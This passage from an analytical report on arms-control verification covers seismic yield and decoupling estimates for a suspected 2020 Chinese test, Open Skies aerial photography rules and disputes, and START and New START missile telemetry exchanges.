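
magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

For a magnitude of 2.75, the logarithm is (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75, or about −2.27, which gives a yield of 0.0054 kilotons, or a little over 5 tons. By the same relation, a 500-ton explosion would have a magnitude of about 4.2 and produce waves about 30 times as high.

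The relation fits China's larger tests well. Waldhauser and colleagues give yields of about 1 to 650 kilotons for past explosions at Lop Nur, with magnitudes of about 4.5 to 6.5. For the two ends of that yield range, the relation predicts magnitudes of 4.45 and 6.56. This agreement is only limited support for the relation, because outside experts probably estimated many of the yields from the magnitudes. Also, an explosion of 5 tons is nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest in that range. If magnitude changes by 1 instead of 0.75 for every tenfold change in yield among such small explosions, the same signal would correspond to about 20 tons.

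The magnitude is also uncertain, and the one event that the bulletin lists for the region on 22 June shows by how much. The centre in Vienna gave it a magnitude of 3.87, while Rodgers and Bermudez report that the US Geological Survey recorded an event of magnitude 4.1 at what seems to be the same minute. If these are the same event, two competent organisations differed by 0.23, which is enough to double an estimated yield, even though they had many more recordings of it than anyone has of the signals at 09:18.

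NORSAR's estimate of 3 to 15 tons, which Osugi reports, is therefore reasonable. Dando had earlier suggested perhaps tens of tons to Brumfiel. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, an August 2026 paper from the Berlin research institute SWP, gives the State Department's estimate as 10 tons. By the relation above, 10 tons would give a magnitude of 2.95, only 0.2 away from the simple calculation. All these figures assume that the event was an unmuffled explosion.

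Decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in a large cavity, could make the true yield much larger than the seismic estimate. An explosion packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and drives it outwards. In a large cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls, so it pushes on them with less force and sends weaker waves into the ground. The strongest effect on record reduced the apparent yield of a nuclear test in a salt dome by a factor of 70, according to a 2012 report by the US National Academies that Liang cites. The same report puts the expected factor in other rock at only 20 to 40. Kitov gives about 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities.

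| Apparent yield | Tunnel, factor 5 to 10 | Factor 20 | Factor 40 | Salt, factor 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tons (NORSAR, lowest) | 15–30 tons | 60 tons | 120 tons | 210 tons |
| 5.4 tons (relation above) | 27–54 tons | 108 tons | 216 tons | 378 tons |
| 10 tons (United States) | 50–100 tons | 200 tons | 400 tons | 700 tons |
| 15 tons (NORSAR, highest) | 75–150 tons | 300 tons | 600 tons | 1,050 tons |

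The possible yields run from 15 tons to about a kiloton, depending on the factor chosen, and the yield affects what China could have learned. The National Academies thought that tests below 100 tons could help a country study weapon safety or develop simple low-yield devices, while larger tests could help it improve its designs.

The salt column is probably the least relevant. Rodgers and Bermudez say Lop Nur suits decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but Liang notes that China conducted its past tests there in granite and other rock. A dry salt lake on the surface doesn't provide a thick body of salt for digging a cavity.

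China could probably have dug a large enough chamber. Kitov estimates that hiding an explosion of about one kiloton would require a chamber with a radius of 20 metres. If the necessary volume grows in proportion to the yield, an explosion of 200 to 400 tons would need a radius of 12 to 15 metres. Containing the radioactive gas might be harder, because it can escape through cracks in hard rock. Osugi pointed out in early 2026 that nobody had announced detecting radioactive material from the event.

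SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions that the treaty allows in weapons experiments are smaller. This reasoning is circular, because that yield comes from multiplying 10 tons by 20 or 40, which analysts should do only if they already have reason to believe that somebody hid the explosion in a cavity. Without that assumption, the signal suggests a blast of about 10 tons, which ordinary explosives could produce.

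American scientists are still trying to learn what a decoupled test looks like. On 30 September 2026 they set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that they set off the explosives in a tunnel to mimic a decoupled nuclear explosion. Such measurements could narrow the range for tunnels, but they can't show what happened in China in 2020.

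### Two events 59 kilometres apart

SWP also suggests that the two signals, 12 seconds apart, could have come from a nuclear explosion in a cavern and then the cavern's collapse. This would fit the accusation, because decoupling requires a cavern.

But a cavern collapse has to happen at the cavern, and the CTBTO placed the two events about 59 kilometres apart, one near 40.65° N, 89.22° E and the other near 41.08° N, 89.63° E.

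The positions may well be wrong by tens of kilometres. NORSAR warned that it could not pin down the location, and the CTBTO's statement gives no margin of error. SWP identifies the station in Kazakhstan as Makanchi. On a map, both positions lie roughly 870 kilometres from Makanchi, in directions less than four degrees apart. If analysts relied mainly on that station, a four-degree error in the direction of one weak signal could explain the whole distance between the two positions.

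The collapse theory therefore remains possible, but the published positions count against it. Anyone with the recordings could test it in two ways. If both events happened in the same place, the lag between compressional and shear waves at a given station should be nearly the same for each. A collapse should also first pull the ground towards the source, whereas an explosion pushes it away. SWP reports neither check, and the signals may be too weak for them. Two small earthquakes or two separate blasts could also explain the 12-second gap.

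SWP's account also contradicts the CTBTO's in other ways. SWP says the station recorded two clearly distinguishable explosions, while the CTBTO called them seismic events and said it could not establish their cause. SWP places them beneath the test site, but Osugi calculates that the CTBTO's positions are well over a hundred kilometres from it. Yeaw's distance of 720 kilometres from the station fits the test site much better than either CTBTO position, so the American and CTBTO locations don't seem to agree. Yeaw also insisted that there was a single explosion, which is hard to reconcile with SWP's report of two.

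SWP still calls the evidence inconclusive. It advises Germany to take the accusation seriously, partly because China has rejected it without a convincing explanation. That is a reasonable basis for caution, but the lack of an explanation is little evidence of what caused the signals.

### The detention of Youlin Chen

Independent analysis depends on researchers being able to publish safely. Chinese state security officers arrested Youlin Chen, a Chinese-born American seismologist, at Beijing's airport on 5 November 2024. China charged him with espionage on 1 May 2025, and his trial had not begun when Landay reported the case for Reuters in July 2026. He was still in detention that September (Tang 2026, *Wife of detained Chinese American scientist hopes Trump brings up his case*).

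Chen studied how to distinguish North Korea's nuclear tests from earthquakes, with funding from the US State Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Valerio and McCarthy write in *US expert on underground nuclear tests detained in China for 18 months* that one of his reports used data from stations in China. His wife says officials have interrogated him more than 100 times about this work. China denies detaining him wrongfully and says its judicial authorities follow the law.

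An adviser to the family told Landay that he believes China wants Chen's help in hiding nuclear tests by decoupling. He offered no direct evidence, and the arrest came 15 months before the United States made its accusation about 2020. The risk to other analysts doesn't depend on this theory. Human rights groups argue that Chinese law allows the authorities to classify public data as secret retroactively, so a scientist could face prosecution for using recordings that were open at the time. The treaty gives member states a right to the network's data, but it can't protect their experts from arrest when they visit colleagues or family in the monitored state.

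### What consultation or an inspection could have added

The shared recordings showed that the ground shook in the Lop Nur region at 09:18, and that the event was far too small for the network to identify. They could not show whether it was an explosion, let alone a nuclear one. States would also have to agree on what counts as a nuclear explosion, which seismic data cannot settle. Liang says that the treaty's negotiators all understood it to ban any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small. Rodgers and Bermudez say that the treaty has no agreed definition.

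The treaty's other tools can't be used until it enters into force. The first is consultation, in which one government asks another to explain a suspicious event, either directly or through the organisation. A state that receives a direct request must reply within 48 hours. China could have supplied recordings from its own stations much closer to Lop Nur, or a mine's blasting records. An honest reply with good local recordings might have ended the dispute, and a refusal would at least have been on record.

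Osugi also suggests that China could have prevented suspicion by giving notice of large chemical explosions, a step the treaty encourages to build confidence. However, the treaty encourages notice only for blasts of 300 tons or more. If the event was an ordinary chemical explosion of about 10 tons, China would have had no reason to announce it.

An on-site inspection could do the most to establish what happened, if the executive council approved it. Inspectors could take soil and gas samples, monitor for small aftershocks and, with further approval, drill. But the treaty's Protocol limits the inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and to 50 kilometres in any direction. The CTBTO's two positions are 59 kilometres apart, so a single inspection could not have covered both, and neither is close to the test site. The United States would have had to decide where to look, perhaps using its own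 intelligence.

A request for an on-site inspection would have had to come quickly. One of the most useful traces of an underground nuclear explosion is argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons hit calcium in the rock. Half of it decays every 35 days. By the time DiNanno spoke in Geneva, more than five and a half years after the event, the amount would have halved almost 60 times, leaving nothing to detect. Inspectors who arrived then could still have searched for a cavity or longer-lived radioactive material, but only if they knew where to drill.

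## Aerial photographs under the Open Skies Treaty

Governments guard photographs of their military sites more closely than recordings of ground motion. Members of the Treaty on Open Skies nevertheless agreed to let one another photograph their whole territory from the air, and gave every member the right to copies of the photographs. They accepted this partly because the treaty limited the detail the cameras could record. It did less to control where the copies went, which became a serious dispute when the United States left in 2020.

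### Photographs of the Sinai

In August 1970 Israel accused Egypt of moving anti-aircraft missiles into a ceasefire zone. An Israeli colonel showed journalists aerial photographs as proof, but nothing on them indicated when or where the Israelis had taken them. Time reported that he asked the journalists to accept the dates on a "word of honor".

After the war of October 1973, Egypt and Israel signed an agreement on 18 January 1974 to separate their forces. The United States told both governments that it would photograph the area from the air about every ten days to two weeks and make the photographs available to both. The Center for Israel Education's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the U.S. Government and the Government of Israel* (2015) reproduces the American memorandum to Israel that contains this commitment. In the same memorandum, the United States promised to consult Israel about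 how to respond if Egypt broke the agreement, so it was not entirely neutral.

A second agreement followed in 1975, and the two sides soon disagreed about the evidence. Israel said Egypt had at least six more battalions than the eight allowed in one zone. UN observers, supported by American intelligence, counted three extra battalions and later only one. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz accused the Americans of deliberately blurring the pictures to hide Egyptian forces. The US government denied this, and it and Israel later agreed that clouds were to blame. JTA's *U.S. Israel to Jointly Interpret Satellite Photographs of Sinai* reports that Israeli intelligence officers then began to examine new pictures with American officers. It mentions no such arrangement for Egypt.

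JTA's *U.S. Sinai Field Mission Moves to New Sinai Location* reports that under the later peace treaty the United States increased its flights to one a week and added ground inspections at least twice a month. Egypt and Israel could both study the pictures but depended on a third state to take them. Under Open Skies, representatives of the observing and observed states flew on the same aircraft.

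### From notice to photograph

In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union allow flights over each other's territory, but Moscow rejected the idea as spying. President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989. Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the treaty in 1992. It took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members.

Each member must accept a quota of flights each year and may make no more flights than it accepts. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus together, while Germany had 12 and Portugal had two, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. No state can use more than half of another's quota.

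The treaty (NTI, *Treaty on Open Skies*) prescribes almost every step of a flight. The observing state notifies the host at least 72 hours before its team arrives, and informs all other members at the same time. The host can insist on supplying the aircraft. If the observing state brings its own, the host's inspectors check that the covers over the camera windows are still in place. These covers open only from outside, so the crew cannot take pictures on the way. The inspectors can then examine the aircraft and its sensors.

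The visitors hand over their planned route at least 24 hours before the flight. The host has four hours to accept the route or propose changes, for example because of the weather, but it can't put any part of its territory off limits. If the two sides still disagree after eight hours, the visitors can call off the flight without losing any of their quota. The aircraft has to fly directly between the declared points and normally can't circle over a site.

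Monitors from the host state fly with the visitors and watch the crew operate the sensors. The crew may not transmit sensor data during the flight. After landing, the two sides seal the film together. The state that develops the film must let up to two officials from the other state watch each step. If there is only one negative, the visitors keep it and the host gets a copy made directly from it. If the visitors' aircraft produced two original negatives, the host chooses first, so the visitors would gain little by tampering with either.

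Digital photographs require a different procedure, which the physicist Spitzer (2019) describes in *Cooperative transparency*. Experts from both sides watch as software converts the camera's raw data into images in an agreed format. They copy the images and check the copies, then erase the raw data and confirm that it has been erased. All members have access to the software's documentation.

Members therefore keep a processed image. They can interpret it again, but unlike test ban members, which receive the raw recordings, they can't repeat the conversion that produced it, so they have to find any software faults before or during the joint processing. For radar, however, the side that didn't supply the aircraft can ask for either the underlying signal data or a finished image.

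Within seven days of leaving, the visitors send all members a report signed by them and the host. Any member can then buy copies of the pictures, but it has to notify the host. The host knows which governments have bought pictures of its territory, but not whom those governments show the pictures to.

### Limits on the cameras

The treaty allows four kinds of sensor and limits the ground resolution of each, which is the smallest distance at which two objects still appear separate. According to *Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, 2004), the negotiators wanted members to be able to identify major weapons reliably but not analyse them in detail.

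| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Photographic camera | 30 centimetres | Types of land vehicle, military buildings |
| Video camera | 30 centimetres | Much the same as the photographic camera |
| Infrared scanner | 50 centimetres | Heat from vehicles and factories, by day or night |
| Radar | 3 metres | Large structures such as airports and ships, even through cloud |

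At a resolution of 30 centimetres, a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 23 by 12 pixels. An analyst can probably tell it from a lorry, but Spitzer notes that the picture is too coarse to identify the tank's antenna.

The resolution depends on how high the aircraft flies:

ground covered by one pixel = altitude × pixel size in the camera ÷ focal length of the lens

Germany chose a camera with pixels of 4.6 micrometres. With its shortest lens, a 23-millimetre one, each pixel covers about 31 centimetres of ground from an altitude of 1,550 metres. At half that altitude, each pixel would cover about 15 centimetres, and a tank would fill four times as many pixels. Members therefore set a minimum altitude for each camera, and the monitors on board check that the crew keeps to it.

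Treaty members set these altitudes through certification, which any member can attend. The state that owns the equipment makes test flights and submits documents about its sensors and software. It then demonstrates the equipment to the other members, answers their remaining questions and repeats the demonstration at a final event. The sensors must also be commercially available to all members, which prevents a rich state from using a camera that nobody else can buy or examine. Russia built its first digital system from forty small cameras with consumer chips and lenses.

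Commercial equipment can still be expensive. Germany spent about 120 million euros to buy and convert one aircraft and train its crews. Most members couldn't justify that for a few flights a year.

The rules on notice also protect the host, because a day's warning of the route gives it enough time to cover sensitive equipment. The flights are therefore better for recording bases and large concentrations of vehicles than for finding small items that a state wants to hide.

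### Why states with satellites took part

In 1992 most analysts thought the United States would learn little from the treaty that it couldn't learn from satellites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). Supporters argued that the United States would still benefit because its allies, most of which had no observation satellites, would be better informed. In *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), Richter considers independent observation especially important for allies in regions of tension.

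Open Skies pictures were also easier to use in a dispute with the state they showed. A government that presents its own satellite image asks others to trust its processing, and may reveal how good its satellites are. With an Open Skies picture, the accused state has watched the flight and the processing and holds a copy, so it can hardly call the picture a forgery, though it can still dispute what the picture means. Spitzer reports that even commercial satellite companies consider this degree of authenticity unmatched, because they process their own images without outside checks.

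However, members were normally allowed to share the pictures only with one another. Journalists and independent researchers therefore couldn't settle a dispute by examining them.

Aircraft also had practical advantages; they could fly below cloud, for example. Germany paid about 50,000 euros a flight to rent Sweden's aircraft, not counting its own team's salaries. A flight could photograph 30 to 50 military sites, so the rental came to about 1,000 to 1,700 euros a site. A single detailed satellite image ordered at short notice could cost several thousand dollars.

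This advantage had narrowed by 2019, when the best commercial satellites offered about the same resolution in visible light. The American arms control expert Michael Krepon, whom Spitzer quotes, thought the treaty had always been more about symbolism than collecting data. That may be true for the United States, but states near Russia that lacked satellites had more use for the pictures.

### Who flew and who analysed

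Members had made 836 flights by the end of 2011 and about 1,500 by October 2019. NATO members agreed not to fly over one another's territory and mostly flew over Russia and Belarus. In 2017 Russia made 42 flights over NATO countries, including seven over the United States. Ukraine made 12 flights that year, Sweden six and Finland two.

The pattern of flights suggests that the right to buy copies was more useful to some members than to others. Neither Spitzer nor *Open Skies*, a 2012 overview by the OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts the treaty's meetings, gives figures for who bought them. In its *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that NATO countries could share their pictures of Russia, while Russia had no one to get pictures of NATO countries from. Russia could buy copies on the same terms as every other member, but most of the pictures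 for sale showed Russia or Belarus.

There is also little public evidence of how much analysis smaller states did. Most members had no suitable aircraft in 2012, so they rented one or joined another country's flight. Some had stopped using their quotas and only accepted flights by others. A government on a shared flight received the pictures, but we can't tell from the number of flights whether it had analysts who could interpret them. As with the test ban, members differed greatly in their ability to use the data they were all entitled to.

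Ukraine seems to have gained the most from sharing flights with other states. It made no flights over Russia before 2014 but has joined shared flights there since 2015. Its foreign ministry said that aerial monitoring and the exchange of information with partners were an important source for assessing the military situation, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine to continue to participate in Treaty on Open Skies*.

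In 2014, as the conflict with Russia began, Ukraine invited extra flights over its own territory, which helped other members monitor activity along the border. Russia says it also accepted 19 flights in the border area that summer. It says the pictures "convincingly proved" that the build-up of Russian forces alleged by Ukrainian and Western politicians had not happened.

The public can't check this claim, because the pictures are confidential. Even a full set might not settle it, because each flight photographed a strip of land on one day, about 24 hours after Russia learned the route. A picture of a tank column is good evidence that the column was there, but if a picture shows an empty field, the column may have moved or its crews may have hidden it.

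### Disputes over routes and cameras

In June 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. Russia said some observing countries had flown back and forth over the region for about 1,600 kilometres, disrupting the region's only international airport. The United States called the limit a violation because treaty members must allow effective observation of all their territory. In 2017 the United States retaliated by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and closing some airfields to overnight stops.

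Russia said that a single 500-kilometre flight could still photograph 77 to 98 per cent of Kaliningrad. The lower figure is plausible in clear weather. From nearly 11 kilometres up, the American panoramic camera covered a strip as much as 23.2 kilometres wide. Over 500 kilometres, it could photograph 11,600 of the region's 15,125 square kilometres, or 77 per cent, if the strips never overlapped. But under low cloud, an aircraft flying at about 2,000 metres covered a strip only 3 kilometres wide with its vertical camera. It could photograph about 10 per cent of the region over 500 kilometres, compared with 32 per cent over 1,600 kilometres. The limit mattered most in bad weather, when satellites were also least useful.

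Russia could also stop a flight when the timing was sensitive. In September 2019 it blocked part of an American-Canadian flight over a large military exercise, although it had approved the route. It said air traffic controllers couldn't keep the aircraft safe, and it offered other dates, which the Americans and Canadians declined. The safety concern may have been genuine, but photographs taken after the exercise would have been much less useful.

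Another dispute began with the 2008 war in Georgia. The treaty forbids flights within ten kilometres of a border with a non-member. Russia recognised the breakaway Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent and began to apply this rule along their borders. Other members objected because they regarded the regions as part of Georgia, which was a member. Georgia responded in 2012 by refusing Russian flights, and in 2018 the dispute stopped all flights under the treaty, according to both Spitzer and the Russian ministry.

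The Congressional Research Service instead attributes the year without flights to American objections to a new Russian camera. This explanation is less convincing because, according to Spitzer, the United States signed the camera's certificate on 26 September 2018, only 15 days after the other states at the event, yet flights didn't resume until 2019.

The United States delayed approving Russia's first digital camera by eight months, until 2014. Some American agencies suspected that it would collect more information than film. Others replied that the same 30-centimetre resolution limit applied to both, and their view prevailed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) describes a similar argument in 2016 over fitting digital sensors to a second type of Russian aircraft. Those who saw little danger pointed out that every treaty member could buy the pictures.

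Both sides were partly right, because the new cameras couldn't resolve smaller objects than the old ones, but they recorded colour and their images were easier to process by computer. A limit on resolution doesn't restrict what better software can extract from thousands of pictures. The same problem would affect any AI records that states considered coarse enough to share.

When the United States announced its withdrawal in May 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Russia appeared to be using the pictures to help target critical infrastructure in America and Europe with conventional missiles, according to The Moscow Times (2020). Russia replied that the United States had insisted on opening all territory to observation, and that American crews also photographed civilian infrastructure in Russia.

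This reply doesn't answer the accusation. Photographing a power station was legal, but members had promised to use the pictures only for the treaty's purposes, which did not include planning an attack. Pompeo's wording was cautious, and the treaty gave members no way to check how another state used its copies. The pictures probably gave Russia little it couldn't get elsewhere, since it had its own satellites and commercial images were about as sharp.

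### Copies for a state that has left

The United States left the treaty on 22 November 2020 and lost its right to buy pictures. But 26 of the 33 remaining members were its NATO allies, and any of them could pass pictures of Russia on to it. Russia could no longer fly over the United States.

*Russia Highlights Unresolved Open Skies Issues* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned in October that America's allies would face "a conflict of obligations". In November the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, demanded written, legally binding promises from the remaining members that they would let Russia fly over American facilities on their territory and would not give Washington data from flights over Russia, according to TASS's *Russia to seek guarantees of flights over US facilities*. TASS's *Moscow vows tough response if parties to Open Skies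 Treaty share data* reports that a Russian negotiator also alleged that Washington was asking its allies to sign documents obliging them to share the data.

The allies did not give the guarantees, according to DW's *Russia starts withdrawing from Open Skies treaty*, and Russia announced in January 2021 that it would leave. The Biden administration decided in May not to rejoin. President Putin signed the withdrawal law in June, according to *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty* (Isachenkov, 2021), and Russia's membership ended in December. Fear that the pictures would reach Washington may not have been the deciding reason, since Russia had also lost its flights over the United States, its main rival.

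Written promises not to share the photographs would have been hard to enforce. The treaty's seals and joint processing protect a picture until each side has its copy, but they can't prevent an intelligence officer from showing it to a colleague in another country. The treaty's article on data limits access to members and use to the treaty's purposes, but it has no procedure for detecting a leak. States that share sensitive data have to assume that a member may leave while its closest allies stay, and that the copies will outlast the agreement. The safest protection is to share only data they could tolerate a rival keeping.

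The treaty remains in force among 32 states, and their commission still meets monthly in Vienna, according to OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. At a review conference in October 2025, a Belarusian diplomat said that the two withdrawals had reduced the treaty's area of coverage by 80 per cent. Belarus still has the right to fly over the other members, but it had relied on its joint arrangement with Russia and has no observation aircraft or trained staff. BelTA's *MFA* (2025) reports Belarus's claim that it asked Germany and Romania about renting an aircraft and that they refused to discuss it.

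## Missile telemetry exchanged under START and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, exchanged recordings from flight tests of their long-range missiles. The state that tested the missile made the recordings alone and handed them over weeks or months later, whereas under Open Skies both sides were on the aircraft when the cameras recorded. The other side had usually been listening to the missile test with its own receivers, so it didn't have to take the recordings on trust.

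### What a missile broadcasts

Engineers fit a test missile with instruments that measure its acceleration and temperature and record when each stage separates. The missile broadcasts these readings, called telemetry, to receivers on land and at sea. Engineers use the readings to judge how well the missile works, and foreign intelligence services can pick up the same signal.

Arms control negotiators were especially interested in throw-weight, the weight of the warheads and related equipment that a missile can send towards its targets. Analysts can estimate it from the physics of rockets. Above most of the atmosphere, the mass that an engine is pushing is:

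mass = fuel burned per second × speed of the exhaust ÷ acceleration

Suppose the last stage burns 40 kilograms of fuel a second, expels the gas at 2,500 metres per second, and is accelerating at 50 metres per second squared just before the engine stops. The remaining mass is then 2,000 kilograms, and subtracting the empty stage gives the throw-weight. An analyst needs the fuel flow or some other evidence of the missile's size as well as the acceleration, because a missile twice as heavy that burned its fuel twice as fast would accelerate identically.

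Telemetry can also show how many warheads a missile releases. Each warhead travels in a re-entry vehicle, a cone that protects it from heat on the way down. A dispenser releases these vehicles one at a time, and because each release makes it lighter, the same thrust accelerates it more. If a dispenser with a loaded weight of 1,000 kilograms releases a 200-kilogram re-entry vehicle, its acceleration under the same thrust rises by 25 per cent.

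### The encryption dispute under SALT II

SALT II, a treaty the two countries signed in 1979, limited their long-range missiles but provided for no inspections. Each side relied on satellites, radar and radio receivers outside the other's territory. If one side encrypted its telemetry, the other lost some of its best evidence.

The negotiators agreed in December 1978 that each side could encrypt telemetry unless doing so impeded verification of the treaty. An American general who opposed the agreement calls this a "Catch 22" in the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He recalls that the Soviet Union promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions, but then refused to let those provisions cover the information the Americans wanted.

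An American official said in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, an article from the time of the dispute, that it would be hard to determine a missile's range, throw-weight and launch weight without the fuel-flow data. Soviet engineers used a one-time code, which made the encrypted channels almost impossible to decipher.

The quarrel worsened when the Soviet Union tested the SS-25, which the United States considered a second new type of land-based missile, prohibited by SALT II. *Violating SALT*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, stated that more than 90 per cent of the test data were encrypted. Even if that figure was right, the hidden data may not have been needed for verification. The United States could have named the channels it needed, but this would have told Moscow what American receivers could pick up and understand. In 1986 President Reagan abandoned the treaty's limits, citing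 encryption among other violations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### Recordings with a key

START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, banned nearly all encryption and jamming of telemetry, which avoided the argument about which data mattered. It also required each side to give the other recordings from every flight test of its long-range land-based and submarine-launched missiles.

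The ban had narrow exceptions. Each side could encrypt data about the front section after it had separated, but only during tests of retired types and two tests a year of one existing type. It could never encrypt data about the stages or the dispensing mechanism. A state can also hide readings from foreign listeners by recording them on board and recovering the tape. START allowed this only for re-entry vehicles during the part of re-entry when hot, charged gas blocks radio signals, with one exception for an old American missile.

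The US State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* required each side to deliver its recordings on magnetic tape within 65 days of a test, with a summary that identified each track and explained any gaps. A recipient that found a tape incomplete or unreadable could complain, and the other side had 45 days to explain the problem or send a new copy.

The tapes could only be played on the right machines, so each side had to demonstrate its equipment and offer the other side the chance to acquire it, along with training and spare parts. The US National Security Agency used Russian machines to process Russian tapes, and three of the machines later went to the agency's museum, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cold War Telemetry Processing Unit*.

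Even with the right machine, the recipient would have had only a string of ones and zeros. Telemetry equipment groups these bits into words and the words into frames, and marks the beginning or end of each frame with a fixed pattern. Someone who starts reading one bit late will misread every word.

The meaning of a word also depends on conventions that the recipient can't see. The eight bits 10011100 stand for 156 if the first bit is the most significant, 57 if the last bit is, and −100 under a common way of writing negative numbers. The recipient still has to find out whether the number is an acceleration or a temperature, and what size each unit is. At half a metre per second squared per unit, 156 means an acceleration of 78 metres per second squared.

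An agreement to share raw data is of little use unless it also provides the information needed to interpret the data. START therefore required the testing state to supply what it called interpretive data. These specified the number of bits in a word and words in a frame, the position of each measurement, the order of the bits, the treatment of negative values, and any compression or error correction. The testing state also had to name the measurements needed to work out acceleration, stage separation and warhead release, and give the factors for converting them into physical values.

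The key covered only some measurements. The official American commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, explains that the others needed only an identifying label, which could be an arbitrary code. The protocol did not require a state to name and convert fuel flow, so an American analyst could read that channel but might have had to work out what it measured.

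Each side also had to calculate the missile's acceleration profile from all relevant measurements and supply it to the other. The profile had to include at least five values a second, with a precision better than a tenth of a metre per second squared, where the measurements allowed it. In the earlier example, an error of that size would change the estimated mass by only about 4 kilograms. The recipient could recalculate the profile from the tape, so a state that supplied a false profile would have had to falsify the tape to match. But START did not require a state to make any particular measurement during a test, and a state that made no relevant measurements could base the profile on engineering estimates.

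### A smaller exchange under New START

START expired in December 2009, and New START took effect in February 2011. The new treaty relied less on telemetry because it limited different things. START had counted warheads by multiplying the number of launchers by the number of warheads attributed to each missile type, so the number a missile released in tests mattered. New START counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile. Each side declared these numbers, and the other could check one missile per inspection, in up to ten inspections a year, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains.

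New START also did not restrict new types of missile, so neither side had to measure throw-weight to tell a new type from an old one. The US State Department's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010) said that telemetry was not needed to verify the treaty and that the exchange was meant to promote openness.

| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Launches covered | All flight tests | An agreed equal number, up to five a year for each side |
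| Who chose them | No choice | The side that launched |
| Encryption | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Banned only on launches that a side might offer |
| Data from re-entry vehicles | Recordings, but no description of the format | Excluded |
| Format and encoding | Supplied for the rest of the missile | Supplied |
| Conversion factors | Supplied for acceleration, separation and warhead release | Not on the required list |
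| Acceleration profile | Supplied | Not on the required list |

New START's telemetry annex, which the US Department of Defense publishes, required the two sides to share less of the information needed to interpret recordings than START had. A recipient could turn a recording back into the numbers that the missile had broadcast, but had no general right to learn what they measured or in what units. The two sides discussed how to carry out the treaty in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The commission's *Agreement Number 2* (2012) settled how much of each flight the recordings had to cover and included data identifying a separation command.

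Recordings also arrived much later. The commission decided on 19 February 2013 how many launches from 2012 to cover, and the two sides had 60 days to hand over the recordings simultaneously. The recording of a January 2012 launch could therefore arrive as late as April 2013, about 15 months after the test.

Critics of New START objected most to letting each side choose which launches to share data from. The Daily Signal predicted that Russia would supply data on its ageing missiles and encrypt tests of new ones. The treaty allowed this. A side had to leave its signal open only on launches it might offer, so it could exchange one recording a year and hide the telemetry from every other launch. This would have ruined a system for measuring new missiles, but New START did not depend on such measurements.

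### Eight agreed exchanges and an expired treaty

The Bilateral Consultative Commission issued a *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* every year from 2012 to 2019. Each decision provided for one telemetry recording from each side, although the treaty allowed up to five. Over the eight years, that came to eight launches a side out of a possible 40. The pandemic prevented the commission from meeting in 2020, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

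Any later exchanges had stopped by 2023. On 28 February 2023, Russia notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and it refused to meet in the commission. The United States considered the suspension invalid but said in June that it would not provide telemetry unilaterally, according to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). The treaty required the two sides to exchange telemetry only on an agreed number of launches, so either side could stop the exchange by declining to agree on a number.

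The loss of telemetry probably did little to weaken verification. In its 2025 *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, the US State Department said it could not determine whether Russia had kept to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads in 2024. It was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limit, but thought Russia might have exceeded it by a small number. The department attributed this uncertainty to the loss of inspections, declarations and notifications, and did not list telemetry among the measures it needed to check the limit.

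New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source as saying there was no dialogue between the two countries. Washington had turned down a Russian offer to keep the old limits because it wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

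The presidents of the United States, Russia and China agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). This general statement does not restore the telemetry exchange, and the United States and Russia are again free to encrypt the telemetry from all their missile tests.

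### Checking a tape against an intercept

The START protocol had no equivalent of the digital signatures on test ban recordings, but a recipient could compare the tape with the broadcast its own receivers had picked up. The American commentary gives this check as a reason for requiring re-entry vehicles, where possible, to broadcast some readings before and after the radio blackout. If those readings matched the tape, the recipient had more reason to trust the tape's data from the blackout.

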